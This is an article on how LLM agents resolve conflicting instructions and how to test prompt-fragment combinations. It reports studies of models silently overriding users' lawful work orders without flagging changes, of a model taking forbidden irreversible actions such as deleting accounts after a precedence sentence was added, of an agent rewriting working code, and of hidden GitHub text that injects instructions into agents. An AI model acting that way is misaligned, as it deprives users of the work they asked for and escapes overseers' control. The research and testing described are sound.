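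Codex joins its instruction files into one text, and OpenAI's documentation explains that closer files override earlier ones "because they appear later". But all 14 open models, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss, usually followed the earlier of two conflicting lines in one message. The models that Codex uses may behave differently, and real instruction files are much longer than one line. Still, a team that relies on this ordering should test it by swapping two conflicting files.

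The third row shows how well the system role protects an operator's policy. On every Qwen model, the policy lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. On gpt-oss, it won most of them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the instruction hierarchy, which probably explains much of the difference, although the families also differ in their chat formats. (On gpt-oss, the operator's policy goes in the developer message, because the format reserves the system message for other details.)

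The gpt-oss models often took no action at all. When Laddha and colleagues counted those replies too, the operator's policy won in only 51% of cases on the larger model and 35% on the smaller. Placing some instructions inside realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words, lowered the policy's share on gpt-oss by 15 to 30 percentage points. A rule in the middle of a long system prompt may therefore be less likely to win than the same rule by itself.

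### The same policy as an ordinary message

Laddha and colleagues also sent the operator's line in an ordinary user message, under the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment." In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, the system message did worse than this copy in all 26 setups, by 6 to 49 points. If the system role protected a policy, the system message should have done better.

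The chat formats may contribute to this because they put the tool definitions in the system or developer message. A policy sent there sits beside the definitions, while the labeled copy comes after them. The drop did not appear in any setup for formatting tasks, which need no tools. But the tool definitions cannot fully explain the drop for gpt-oss. Its tasks on ordering steps and refusing actions also come with tools, and in those tasks the real developer message raised the policy's share by 19 to 26 points.

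The role had a clearer effect when the policy came last. gpt-oss followed a real developer message at the end in 88% of conflicts, compared with 54 to 63% for the labeled copy. Qwen 3 also followed a late system message more often than an early one, but in seven of ten setups it still followed the late one less than half the time. Moving a policy to the end doesn't work for every model, because Qwen 3.5's format accepts a system message only at the start. Where a model favors later text, an attacker's text in a tool result can benefit too.

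### From two instructions to three

Testing every pair of sources would be convenient if the results predicted what happens when three or more conflict. They would do so if each source had a fixed strength *w*, with

share of conflicts that A wins = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C)

This is *Luce's choice axiom*, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If instructions from the operator, the user and a tool result had strengths 3, 2 and 1, the operator's would win 60% of conflicts with the user's alone and 50% of conflicts among all three.

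But models need not work this way. Suppose the operator, user and tool each win half of their two-way conflicts. One model might rank them in a random order each time, so that each wins a third of the three-way conflicts. Another might rank them operator, user, tool half the time and in reverse the other half, so that the user never wins a three-way conflict. Two-way tests could not distinguish these models, because both would produce even results for every pair.

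Laddha and colleagues fitted several formulas to the results of conflicts between two sources, then used them to forecast the results of conflicts among three and five. Including whether each instruction came before or after the task improved a formula based on position in all 26 setups. On Qwen 3, for example, the later of two instructions had a smaller advantage when both came before the task, perhaps because an instruction after the task reads like a correction. Giving each source its own strength improved the forecasts in both gpt-oss setups and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 setups, but in only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 setups.

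Even a forecast based on the observed outcomes for the same sources in the same order would correctly predict the winner in only 44 to 70% of replies. Developers therefore need to repeat each test several times and include the larger conflicts their agent is likely to encounter. It is risky to compare no more than two prompt fragments at a time, as the telephone system that checked scripts during calls did with features.

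### 1,650 sessions of Claude Code

WhoWins did not test commercial models, but an earlier experiment, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), examined some of the same questions in Claude Code. It included 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A CLAUDE.md file contained an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence shows that the agent followed the instruction.

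| What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradicting instruction in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

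None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the intervals are too wide to support McMillan's conclusion that position and the number of files have no effect larger than about 6 points. Moving the instruction from the top to the bottom lowered compliance by 5.9 points, with an interval from roughly −12 to 0, so a loss of 10 points is still possible. The interval for using four files instead of one is nearly the same.

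The evidence on contradiction is firmer. The difference was 0.3 points, with an interval of about −4 to +5 if every function is treated as independent. The true interval is wider because functions from the same session tend to have the same outcome. McMillan's Bayesian analysis favored no effect by about 19 to 1 over an alternative that allowed one. For file length, the ratio in favor of no effect was about 10 to 1, and the shortest file had the lowest compliance, contrary to the usual advice to keep such files short.

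The contradiction was mild, however. The second file told the agent not to add comments inside functions and allowed only documentation above them. The instruction about "// @tracked" was more specific and explained that an audit system needed the marker. A model could easily treat it as an exception, just as most people would treat the ban on TodoWrite during a commit. A file that banned "// @tracked" by name would be a harder test.

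The task and the point in the session mattered more than the structure of the files. The agent added the comment to 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard but to only 45% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. The odds of including the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function (95% interval 4.9 to 6.3%). At that rate, 70% compliance on the first function would fall to about 57% on the eleventh. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. An agent can evidently drop an instruction even when no other instruction opposes it.

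### How far the open-model results carry

McMillan's experiment is a reason not to apply the WhoWins percentages to Claude. The harness imported the second file at the top of CLAUDE.md, and Claude Code loads imported text before the rest, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the contradicting instruction came first. In WhoWins, the first of two lines in one message usually won on the open models, but in McMillan's experiment the contradicting instruction made no measurable difference on Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is indirect because one of McMillan's instructions was more specific than the other, while the options in WhoWins differ only in the value they require.

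The open models also differ too much to represent models in general. When the operator's policy came first, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 76% of conflicts, while Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, did so in 35 to 37%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety among eight models. Some favored the system message, some favored the user's, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction was in. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models.

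Leading commercial models have had extensive training on the hierarchy, so gpt-oss is probably a better guide to them than Qwen is. A model that does well on one part of the hierarchy may not do well on another. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found in *IH-Benchmark* that models that reliably follow the system message over the user can still follow text in a tool's output over the user. A developer who wants to know how an agent behaves has to run such tests on its own model and harness, and repeat them when either changes.

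### Numbered priorities

If roles offer too few levels, a harness could give each instruction a numerical rank. Zhang and colleagues tested this by wrapping every instruction in a numbered tag and telling the model that the lower number wins. If two conflicting instructions have the same number, the later one wins. For example, if instruction 7 asks for two-space indents, instruction 3 asks for four-space indents, and instruction 9 asks for tabs, the code should use four-space indents.

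The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. About half are short programming problems with conflicting style rules, and the rest come from instructions for 46 real agents. The researchers assigned the priority numbers at random, so models could not use common sense to guess which instruction should win. To pass a task, a model had to follow every winning instruction, and on programming problems its code also had to work.

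| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% |

These were leading models in April 2026, and their successors may do better. The scores also understate how often the models followed each instruction, because a model must follow every winning instruction to pass a task. A programming problem has six on average, and a model that followed each one 86% of the time, independently, would follow all six in about 40% of tasks.

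A second experiment shows more directly that conflicts were part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed and added losing ones. Scores were 7 points (Qwen3.5-9B) to 24 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) lower with twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts. Because levels and conflicts increased together, the experiment does not separate their effects.

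More reasoning helped considerably. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the programming tasks without reasoning and 60.9% at its high setting. When Zhang and colleagues tried a second tag format, in which the higher number wins, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored about 8 points lower on programming tasks. Changing the numbers slightly without changing their order altered the result on 8 to 17% of tasks for five of six models, although some of that may be variation between runs.

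Numbered priorities work better when only two instructions conflict. In the two-instruction WhoWins test, the larger Qwen 3.5 models with reasoning on followed the declared order in 94 to 99% of the replies that chose either instruction, and gpt-oss did so in 92 to 94%. When replies that chose neither are also counted, every setup followed the order in less than 95% of replies.

### What a ranking can settle

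A declared order of precedence helps most when two instructions plainly contradict each other and somebody knows which matters more. Even then, the model may not follow it, because the declaration is just one more instruction in the prompt and the lower-priority instruction is still there. In a telephone exchange, by contrast, software applied the priorities among treatments for a busy line, so the lower-priority treatment did nothing. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of conflicts between saved memories and skills, calls a declared order "a bias, not a guarantee". The most compliant model in the study still went against the declared order in 10% of conflicts over permissions.

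The same study found that a declared order of precedence can do harm when a model obeys it. One model usually refused to take irreversible actions forbidden in the user's saved memory, such as deleting accounts or migrating a database. After the researchers added one general sentence about which source takes precedence, the model took the forbidden action in most runs, even though the sentence didn't mention safety, permissions or irreversible actions. Someone may write such a sentence with formatting conflicts in mind, but it applies equally to a ban on deleting accounts. The telephone standards avoided this problem by settling each pair of services separately, which required many more entries.

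A ranking also does not establish whether two instructions conflict. If the model treats a ban as an exception to a general rule, it may never apply the ranking. If it wrongly identifies a conflict, it may discard an instruction it could have followed. A ranking also does not help with interference when there is no opposing instruction to outrank.

When a rule must hold, the harness can enforce it instead of leaving the choice to the model. Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, for anything that must happen every time, such as a check before each commit. For ordinary conflicts between files, Microsoft advises users to remove or narrow one of the conflicting rules instead of adding another to compensate. If a programmer's personal file specifies one software library and the project requires another, she can limit her own rule to her other projects.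 The model then receives only one instruction that applies, so the outcome no longer depends on the instructions' position, role or label.

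## Testing combinations before release

Developers can look for conflicts between fragments before release, but testing each fragment separately is not enough. As *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) points out, a skill is "inert text until a model reads it", so any test of a skill also tests the model and the rest of the prompt. A project's usual automated checks can miss these problems. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but did not solve significantly more tasks. The project's automated checks had missed every specific decline in quality that the paper describes.

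A more thorough procedure has four steps:

1. *Screen the text.* A program compares the assembled prompt with the approved version and applies fixed rules like Mason's, such as looking for a command and a ban that concern the same tool. This is cheap, but it cannot detect interference between texts that do not contradict each other. Unlike the telephone engineers' filters, the screen does not have to decide which pairs get a closer look, because the next step includes them all.
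2. *Test combinations.* The developer runs the agent with different sets of fragments, chosen so that every pair occurs together at least once. The tests should include behavior that the fragments are not meant to change.
3. *Repeat the runs.* A model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so a single run of each configuration shows little.
4. *Retest after changes* to a fragment, a tool description or the model.

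### How many options it takes to cause a failure

The second step borrows from *combinatorial testing*, a method for ordinary software with many options. The main evidence for this method comes from studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a two-factor fault might appear only when a program receives an altitude of 0 and a volume below 2.2. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

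Testing every pair of option values will trigger every fault that exhaustive testing would, provided no failure depends on more than two options. Some failures do depend on more, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which tests of all pairs could have found between 50% and 97% of faults.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for prompts. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up documents before answering. Only one of the 11 possible interactions, between two features, had an interval that excluded zero, and one result out of 11 could be due to chance. Liu reports a possible interaction among three fragments, but it comes from a single run and its interval, from 0.004 to 0.352, barely excludes zero. Liu's abstract also names retrieval as one of the three, although the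 experiment had no retrieval fragment. This evidence is thin, but it gives no reason to start with combinations larger than pairs.

### Four configurations for three fragments

A *covering array* is a small set of test configurations in which every combination of values of any two options occurs at least once. (Stronger arrays do the same for any three or more.) Suppose an agent has three optional fragments: A asks for short replies, B asks for explanations, and C introduces a to-do list. There are 2^3 = 8 possible configurations, but four are enough:

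| Configuration | A: short replies | B: explanations | C: to-do list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Across the four rows, each pair of fragments (A and B, A and C, B and C) takes each of its four combinations exactly once: off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on. No row has all three fragments on, so the array could miss a problem that needs all three.

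If the developer offers short replies and explanations as alternatives in one menu, A and B can no longer both be on. Configuration 4 is then impossible, but it was the only test of A without C and the only test of B without C. Two new configurations have to replace it, one with only A on and one with only B on, for a total of five.

Testing requires at least five configurations. Two test A with B off, one with C and one without. Two test B with A off, one with C and one without. The fifth tests A and B both off.

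Forbidding combinations can also reduce the number of configurations the developer has to test, because the forbidden combinations no longer need testing. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an example with five options that takes six configurations to test. Forbidding one combination leaves the number at six, forbidding a second reduces it to five, and forbidding a third raises it back to six.

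### Eight configurations for twenty fragments

Twenty on/off fragments allow 1,048,576 prompts but form only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, so an array that covers every pair has to include 760 combinations. It can do this with eight configurations.

In the array, each fragment is on in four of the eight configurations and off in the other four. No two fragments may have the same pattern or exactly opposite patterns. There are 70 ways to choose four configurations out of eight. Keeping only one pattern from each opposite pair leaves 35, more than enough for 20 fragments.

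This works because any missing combination would break one of the rules. If fragments D and E were never on together, E would have to be on in the four configurations where D is off, and their patterns would be opposite. If D were never on without E, E would be on in the same four configurations as D, and their patterns would be identical. The same argument covers the two remaining combinations.

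Serra and colleagues give the exact minimum for any number of on/off options. For *k* options, it is the smallest *N* for which

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven configurations can cover at most C(6, 4) = 15 options and eight can cover C(7, 4) = 35, so 20 options need eight. Twelve configurations would be enough for 462 options.

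Real fragments often depend on one another. In Claude Code's April 2026 prompt, some of the 20 conditional fragments required or excluded others. If the rest switched independently, a tester can pick 16 of the 20 that don't restrict one another. The formula gives eight configurations for those 16, so the whole prompt needs at least eight. NIST's free program ACTS can generate arrays for larger problems.

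### What randomness costs

According to JMP's statistical software guide *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), runs in the usual applications of covering arrays are typically deterministic, so repeating one is wasteful. A language model's output can vary between runs, so each combination needs repeated tests, which account for most of the cost.

Suppose an agent passes a test in 95% of runs with one prompt, and the developer wants to know whether another prompt has lowered this to 90%. Each prompt is one *arm* of the comparison. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

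n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% *power*. With these rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

A test that looks only for a decline, and not for a change in either direction, would need 341. Larger declines are much cheaper to detect:

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Runs per arm |
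|---|---|
| 94% | 8,155 |
| 90% | 432 |
| 85% | 138 |
| 75% | 47 |

Comparing each of the eight configurations with one reference prompt would take 9 × 432 = 3,888 runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a proposal for testing agents, estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would make the total roughly $19,000 to $58,000. The paper's experiments on simpler tasks cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the total would be about $116.

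If each of the eight comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to about a third. Dividing the 5% threshold by eight corrects for this but raises the number of runs needed to about 700 per arm. The runs should also cover many different tasks, because 432 attempts at one task would give little information about any other.

A developer can save money by looking for large failures first. With 47 runs per arm, all eight comparisons take 423 runs and would usually reveal a fall to 75%. The developer can then use further runs to test the configurations that look suspicious.

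Developers can also save runs by using a *sequential test*, in which they update the evidence after each run and stop once it is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. If a developer is testing whether the success rate is 95% or 90%, each failure doubles the odds in favor of 90%, because failures are twice as common at that rate. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. With the same 5% and 80% targets, testing stops when the product of these factors reaches 16 or falls to 0.21. The developer could therefore report a decline if the first four runs all failed, or no decline if the first 29 all succeeded.

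Bhardwaj found that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. His system can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. He claims savings of up to 100% from analyzing recordings of earlier runs, but recordings made with the old prompt cannot show how the agent behaves with a new one.

### From a failing configuration to a pair

Each configuration of 20 fragments contains 190 pairs of values, so a failure has many possible causes. The developer can rule out pairs that also occurred in configurations that passed, then remove fragments one at a time, as xAI and Anthropic did, to see which ones the failure depends on. Both steps also need repeated runs.

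The array can also measure the effect of single fragments. Each fragment is on in four configurations and off in four, so 108 runs of each configuration, 864 in all, give 432 runs with the fragment and 432 without it. That is enough to detect a drop in the average success rate from 95% to 90% when any one fragment is on. This measurement could miss a conflict between two fragments, because they may be on together in only one of the eight configurations.

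### Trials on real prompts

In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) applied covering arrays to the Claude Code prompt from his audit. He judged that 22 of its 56 fragments could be removed without breaking tools or security rules, and wrote one test for each. He first removed each fragment alone, then used a covering array to remove them in pairs. The pairwise tests used only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

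In English, removing any fragment made the model follow the instructions less well overall. The average change for pairs was −0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt was translated into Spanish and the user still wrote in English, the average was +0.010. It fell to −0.055 when Mason rewrote three of the Spanish fragments as statements of fact instead of commands. He concludes that the instructions reinforce each other in English and interfere with each other in Spanish, because commands carry different force in the two languages.

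The evidence for this is weak. Mason ran each test only three times, and Haiku judged some of its own replies. When he removed single fragments, he compared all the results in each language with a single score for the full prompt. If that score was high by chance in English, every removal would look harmful, and if it was low by chance in Spanish, removals would look helpful. Running the full prompts many more times would show whether this happened.

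His study does show that such tests can be affordable, since all the experiments together cost $69. Eight configurations can include all 231 pairs formed by 22 fragments, but eight average scores are too few to measure each pair's effect separately.

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) designed experiments for prompts that can include only a fixed number of fragments. Each fragment, and each pair of fragments, appears as close to equally often as possible. They tried the method on school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. If a developer tests only a few prompts, some pairs may never appear together, so the method is better suited to finding fragments that matter individually than to finding conflicts.

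### Retesting after a change

Lin and Liu propose four kinds of regression test, meaning a test that checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Their job-rating agent can illustrate all four:

| Kind of test | What the developer compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional consistency | A fragment's behavior alone and in the full prompt | Rate the same jobs with only the scoring instructions, then with every file |
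| Module-interaction regression | Existing behavior before and after adding a fragment | Rate the jobs again after adding the recipe instructions |
| Format-perturbation robustness | Behavior before and after changes to the layout of other fragments | Rate the jobs again after changing headings and the order of sections |
| Model-migration testing | The same prompt on the old and new models | Rate the jobs again when a new model replaces Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

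Lin and Liu used only one model, so they did not run a migration test. Their definition of the interaction test mentions only added fragments, but the only change that had a detectable effect in their experiment was an edit to an existing file. Developers should also run the test after edits and removals. None of the four open-source agent systems that Lin and Liu surveyed had automated tests of how its prompts affected behavior. One, OpenHands, tested only whether its prompt templates produced text correctly.

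With a covering array, some of this retesting takes fewer runs. If a developer edits one of the 20 fragments, only the four configurations that include it change. The results for the other four still hold unless the model also changes, which makes all eight results out of date. Adding a twenty-first fragment also changes only four configurations, and it does not require a ninth because 15 of the 35 patterns are still unused.

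*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking method or the main body of documents changes. An agent that uses MCP servers needs another trigger, because a server's author can change a tool description without the agent's developer releasing anything. The test harness could compare each description with the version the developer tested and report any difference.

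Testers should report more than a single average. *The Regression Tax* (2026) recommends counting gains and losses separately, because a change that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others leaves the total the same. *CASPER* (2026) tracks groups of similar tasks, which can reveal a loss on one kind of work.

### What the tests miss

A pairwise array may omit a combination of three fragments that causes a failure. Twenty on/off fragments form 1,140 groups of three, with 9,120 combinations of values in total. NIST's rule of thumb is that the size of an array is proportional to v^t log n, where n is the number of options, v is the number of values each option can take, and t is the number of options tested together. Covering groups of three instead of pairs would therefore roughly double the number of configurations for on/off fragments.

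Small effects that add up in log-odds are harder to catch, because a typical configuration in the array has only about half the fragments on. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs and each of 20 fragments adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the rate is 13% with nine fragments on but 80% with all twenty. A developer can test the full set without adding a ninth configuration by choosing each fragment's pattern so that it is "on" in the first configuration. If some fragments exclude others, the developer should test the largest sets that users can have.

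An on/off array also doesn't account for the order of the fragments. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied skills trained into a model rather than written as text. Of 72 trained versions, 70 would have passed a test alone, but every ordered pair interfered when the model had to use both skills in one call. The paper suggests that libraries of text skills should test pairs in both orders. If the order of the fragments can vary, running each configuration in one order and then in reverse tests every pair both ways and only doubles the number of runs.

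Developers cannot test text that users have not written yet, but they can test samples of typical instruction files instead. The number of possible combinations is still enormous. Lin and Liu mention OpenClaw, an agent system with more than 10,000 community-contributed skills, which form about 50 million pairs. They suggest covering designs as one way to choose what to test. By the formula, 17 configurations would cover every pair of settings for 10,000 on/off options, but each configuration would have about 5,000 skills on at once. A user who installs 20 skills has only 190 pairs, and covering all the pairs with sets of that size would take more than 263,000 configurations. For a library this large, it is more realistic to test the sets of skills that people install most often.

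A tested configuration can still fail in ways that its tests don't measure. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that derives tests from the rules in a prompt. On 22 prompts, its tests led four models to produce more invalid outputs than a simpler generator's tests did. But a prompt's rules don't list everything users expect. Claude Code's 25-word limit harmed its programming, for example, but a test of that rule would have checked only the length of its text.

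Existing tests also miss much of the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined points in agent harnesses where the software chooses between actions based on the model's output. Of the 98 such points that controlled the agent's overall course of work, the projects' tests fully covered 14 and missed 62 entirely.

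## Telling users which instruction won

Testing before release cannot catch every conflict, because users keep adding their own instructions. When an agent ignores one of these, the user can often fix the problem by deleting a line or changing a setting. But first she has to learn that two instructions conflicted, which one took effect and where it came from.

### Models that notice a conflict and don't mention it

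The simplest way for her to find out would be for the model to tell her. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. The team wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and GPT-4o added requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote new requirements that contradicted the existing ones, and student annotators corrected the results. One request called for an email of exactly five sentences and also for at least ten. Adding one contradiction at a time produced 864 requests with a single conflict.

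The best models were good at finding conflicts when asked whether a request contained one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's published scores imply that it caught about 852 of the 864 conflicts, but also that it reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 requests that had none.

The models mentioned conflicts much less often when they were simply asked to carry out the requests. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without acknowledging them in 97.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked the user to clarify, but in 9% of cases it made the choice itself and told the user. The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six.

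He and colleagues then began each request with an instruction telling the model to look for conflicts and ask about any it found.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the instruction | Asked about a real conflict, with it | Asked about a conflict that did not exist, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
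| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Whether users would tolerate this depends on how common real conflicts are. If 50 of every 1,000 requests contained one, GPT-4o would ask about 48 of them and about 380 of the other 950, so almost nine in ten of its questions would be unnecessary.

The four models in the table date from 2024, and Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so current models may do better. The test was also easier on users than an agent would be in one respect, because both halves of each contradiction were in the user's own message, which she could reread, whereas she usually can't reread a skill or a system prompt.

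Laddha and colleagues found even less disclosure when they tested open-weight models on instructions from competing sources. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. They identified these replies by keyword search, so they may have missed some with unusual wording. The figure also leaves out replies that followed neither instruction, some of which may have been questions to the user.

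Users also can't tell from the order of the instructions which one won. The models that He and colleagues tested were more likely to follow the later of two contradictory requirements in one message, while those that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the earlier one.

### An outdated instruction file

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that current agents can be much more forthcoming. An instruction file becomes stale when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. For instance, after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its skill files for agents still listed version 18 for another 13 days.

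Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In some, the file required the "print" command for status messages while the code used a logging system. Each agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. Xu and Wu ran each agent on every project twice, once with an extra rule in the user's own instruction file and once without it. The rule was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation differed, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply.

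| | Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) | Codex CLI (GPT-6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the stale file, without the rule | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the rule | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file, without the rule | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the code, with the rule | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with the rule | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

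Across both agents, the rule raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. It also stopped Codex CLI from rewriting working code. Before that, these rewrites had made the project's own tests fail in 17 of the 20 runs.

Claude Code correctly reported that the file and the code disagreed, but its reports could have misled a programmer about what to fix. One reply listed modules whose logging and other conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". A programmer relying on this might have changed the modules, although the error was in the file. A notice should therefore state whether the agent followed the file or the code, without implying that the other is wrong.

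Xu and Wu did not test the added rule's two functions separately, so the request to list inconsistencies might have been enough by itself to make Codex CLI report them. Every project contained conflicts, so the experiment also can't show how often the agents would report nonexistent ones. Such false reports were the weakness of He and colleagues' instruction.

Giving the code precedence would do harm if CLAUDE.md were newer than the code. A team that has decided to replace printing with logging might add the new rule to CLAUDE.md before converting its old modules. An agent following Xu and Wu's rule would keep writing code that prints, and the list of inconsistencies at the end of its reply would be the programmer's main clue that something had gone wrong.

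### When the model overrides the user

Models sometimes override the user's own request even when no other instruction conflicts with it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful work orders from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that had already been negotiated or writing a personnel policy. It counted a silent override whenever a model weakened or changed what the order required without flagging the change.

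Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest were Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%, and the 13 models from other families averaged 5.8%. The gap was widest in areas such as law and personnel. On legal orders, the two Claude models did this 70.8% of the time and the rest 19.9%.

AlShikh is cofounder and chief technology officer of Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses, according to his MIT Technology Review speaker profile, *Waseem AlShikh*. He therefore has a commercial interest in how competing models compare. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its size depends on which orders he chose and what he counted as a change. Someone without a stake in the result should repeat the study with different orders.

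When two prompt fragments clash, somebody can find and edit one of them. In a silent override, the model substitutes its own judgment for an instruction because of a preference it learned in training. No list of loaded instructions would reveal that preference, and there is no setting to change it. The user could repeat the instruction more firmly or switch to another model.

The two cases look the same to the user, who sees only a draft that differs from what she asked for. The cause might be the model's judgment, a line in the operator's prompt or a skill her employer installed. Unless something identifies the cause, she doesn't know whether to rephrase her request, complain to the operator or talk to a colleague.

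### What products already show

Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would publish its system prompts, as ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A reader can check that version for a rule about the length of answers, for instance, but other chats may contain different text. A published prompt also shows only what a company meant to send. In July 2025, for example, old lines reached Grok by accident.

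Claude Code lets users inspect their own sessions, and outside developers have built tools that go further.

| Tool | What a user can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `/context` | What is taking up the context window, including the instruction files and skills that loaded | Which instructions the model followed |
| `/permissions` and `/status` | The permission rules in force, and which sources of settings are active | Conflicts between instructions written as prose |
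| The prompt audit | Contradictions and outdated lines in the user's and project's files | By default, Anthropic's own prompt and text from MCP servers |
| Safe mode | Whether a problem disappears when customizations are off | Which customization caused it |
| claude-trace | The full text that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, and the replies | Why the model chose one instruction over another |
| cchistory | What Anthropic changed between two versions | The user's own instructions |

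Claude Code can report which of several conflicting settings won because the harness picks the winner. Anthropic's *Debug your config* ranks an organization's managed settings first, then a person's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the person's general ones. When prose instructions conflict, there is no winner to report until the model has acted. If a file has loaded and Claude still doesn't follow one of its instructions, the guide can only list likely reasons, such as vague wording, a very long file or a conflict with another file.

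The harness does display one choice about instruction files. Anthropic explains that when the harness finds no CLAUDE.md and loads AGENTS.md instead, an interactive session shows a line with the location of the loaded file. Users can rely on that line because it comes from the same software that selected the file.

Zechner (2025) describes in *cchistory* how he built the last two tools in the table. Claude-trace records the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. Cchistory downloads old versions of Claude Code, sends each one the message "hello", and compares the resulting prompts and tool descriptions. It has to run each version because Claude Code fills in parts of the prompt only at startup.

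One comparison helped Zechner explain a change he had noticed in his own work. Claude had kept running a search command called grep, and his shortcut for that command was faulty. In a newer tool description, Anthropic instructed the model never to run grep that way, and the trouble largely stopped, though he also repaired the shortcut. He could not have seen from Claude's behavior alone that Anthropic had changed the instruction.

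Some instructions never appear in a list of instruction files. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined text on GitHub that is invisible on the displayed page but reaches an AI agent. In one category of 374 cases, about 40% were settings for a team's own AI reviewer. Forty-three requested reviews in Japanese. About 11% were agent plans that the writers had deliberately hidden from human reviewers. Claude Code, by contrast, removes hidden comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model, so that maintainers can leave notes for one another. A colleague who reads the page or file can therefore see different instructions from the agent that works from it.

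In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 27.1% considered agents transparent and 62.6% considered them partly or conditionally so. That fits the tools above, which can show a determined user most of what went into a session but not how the model used it.

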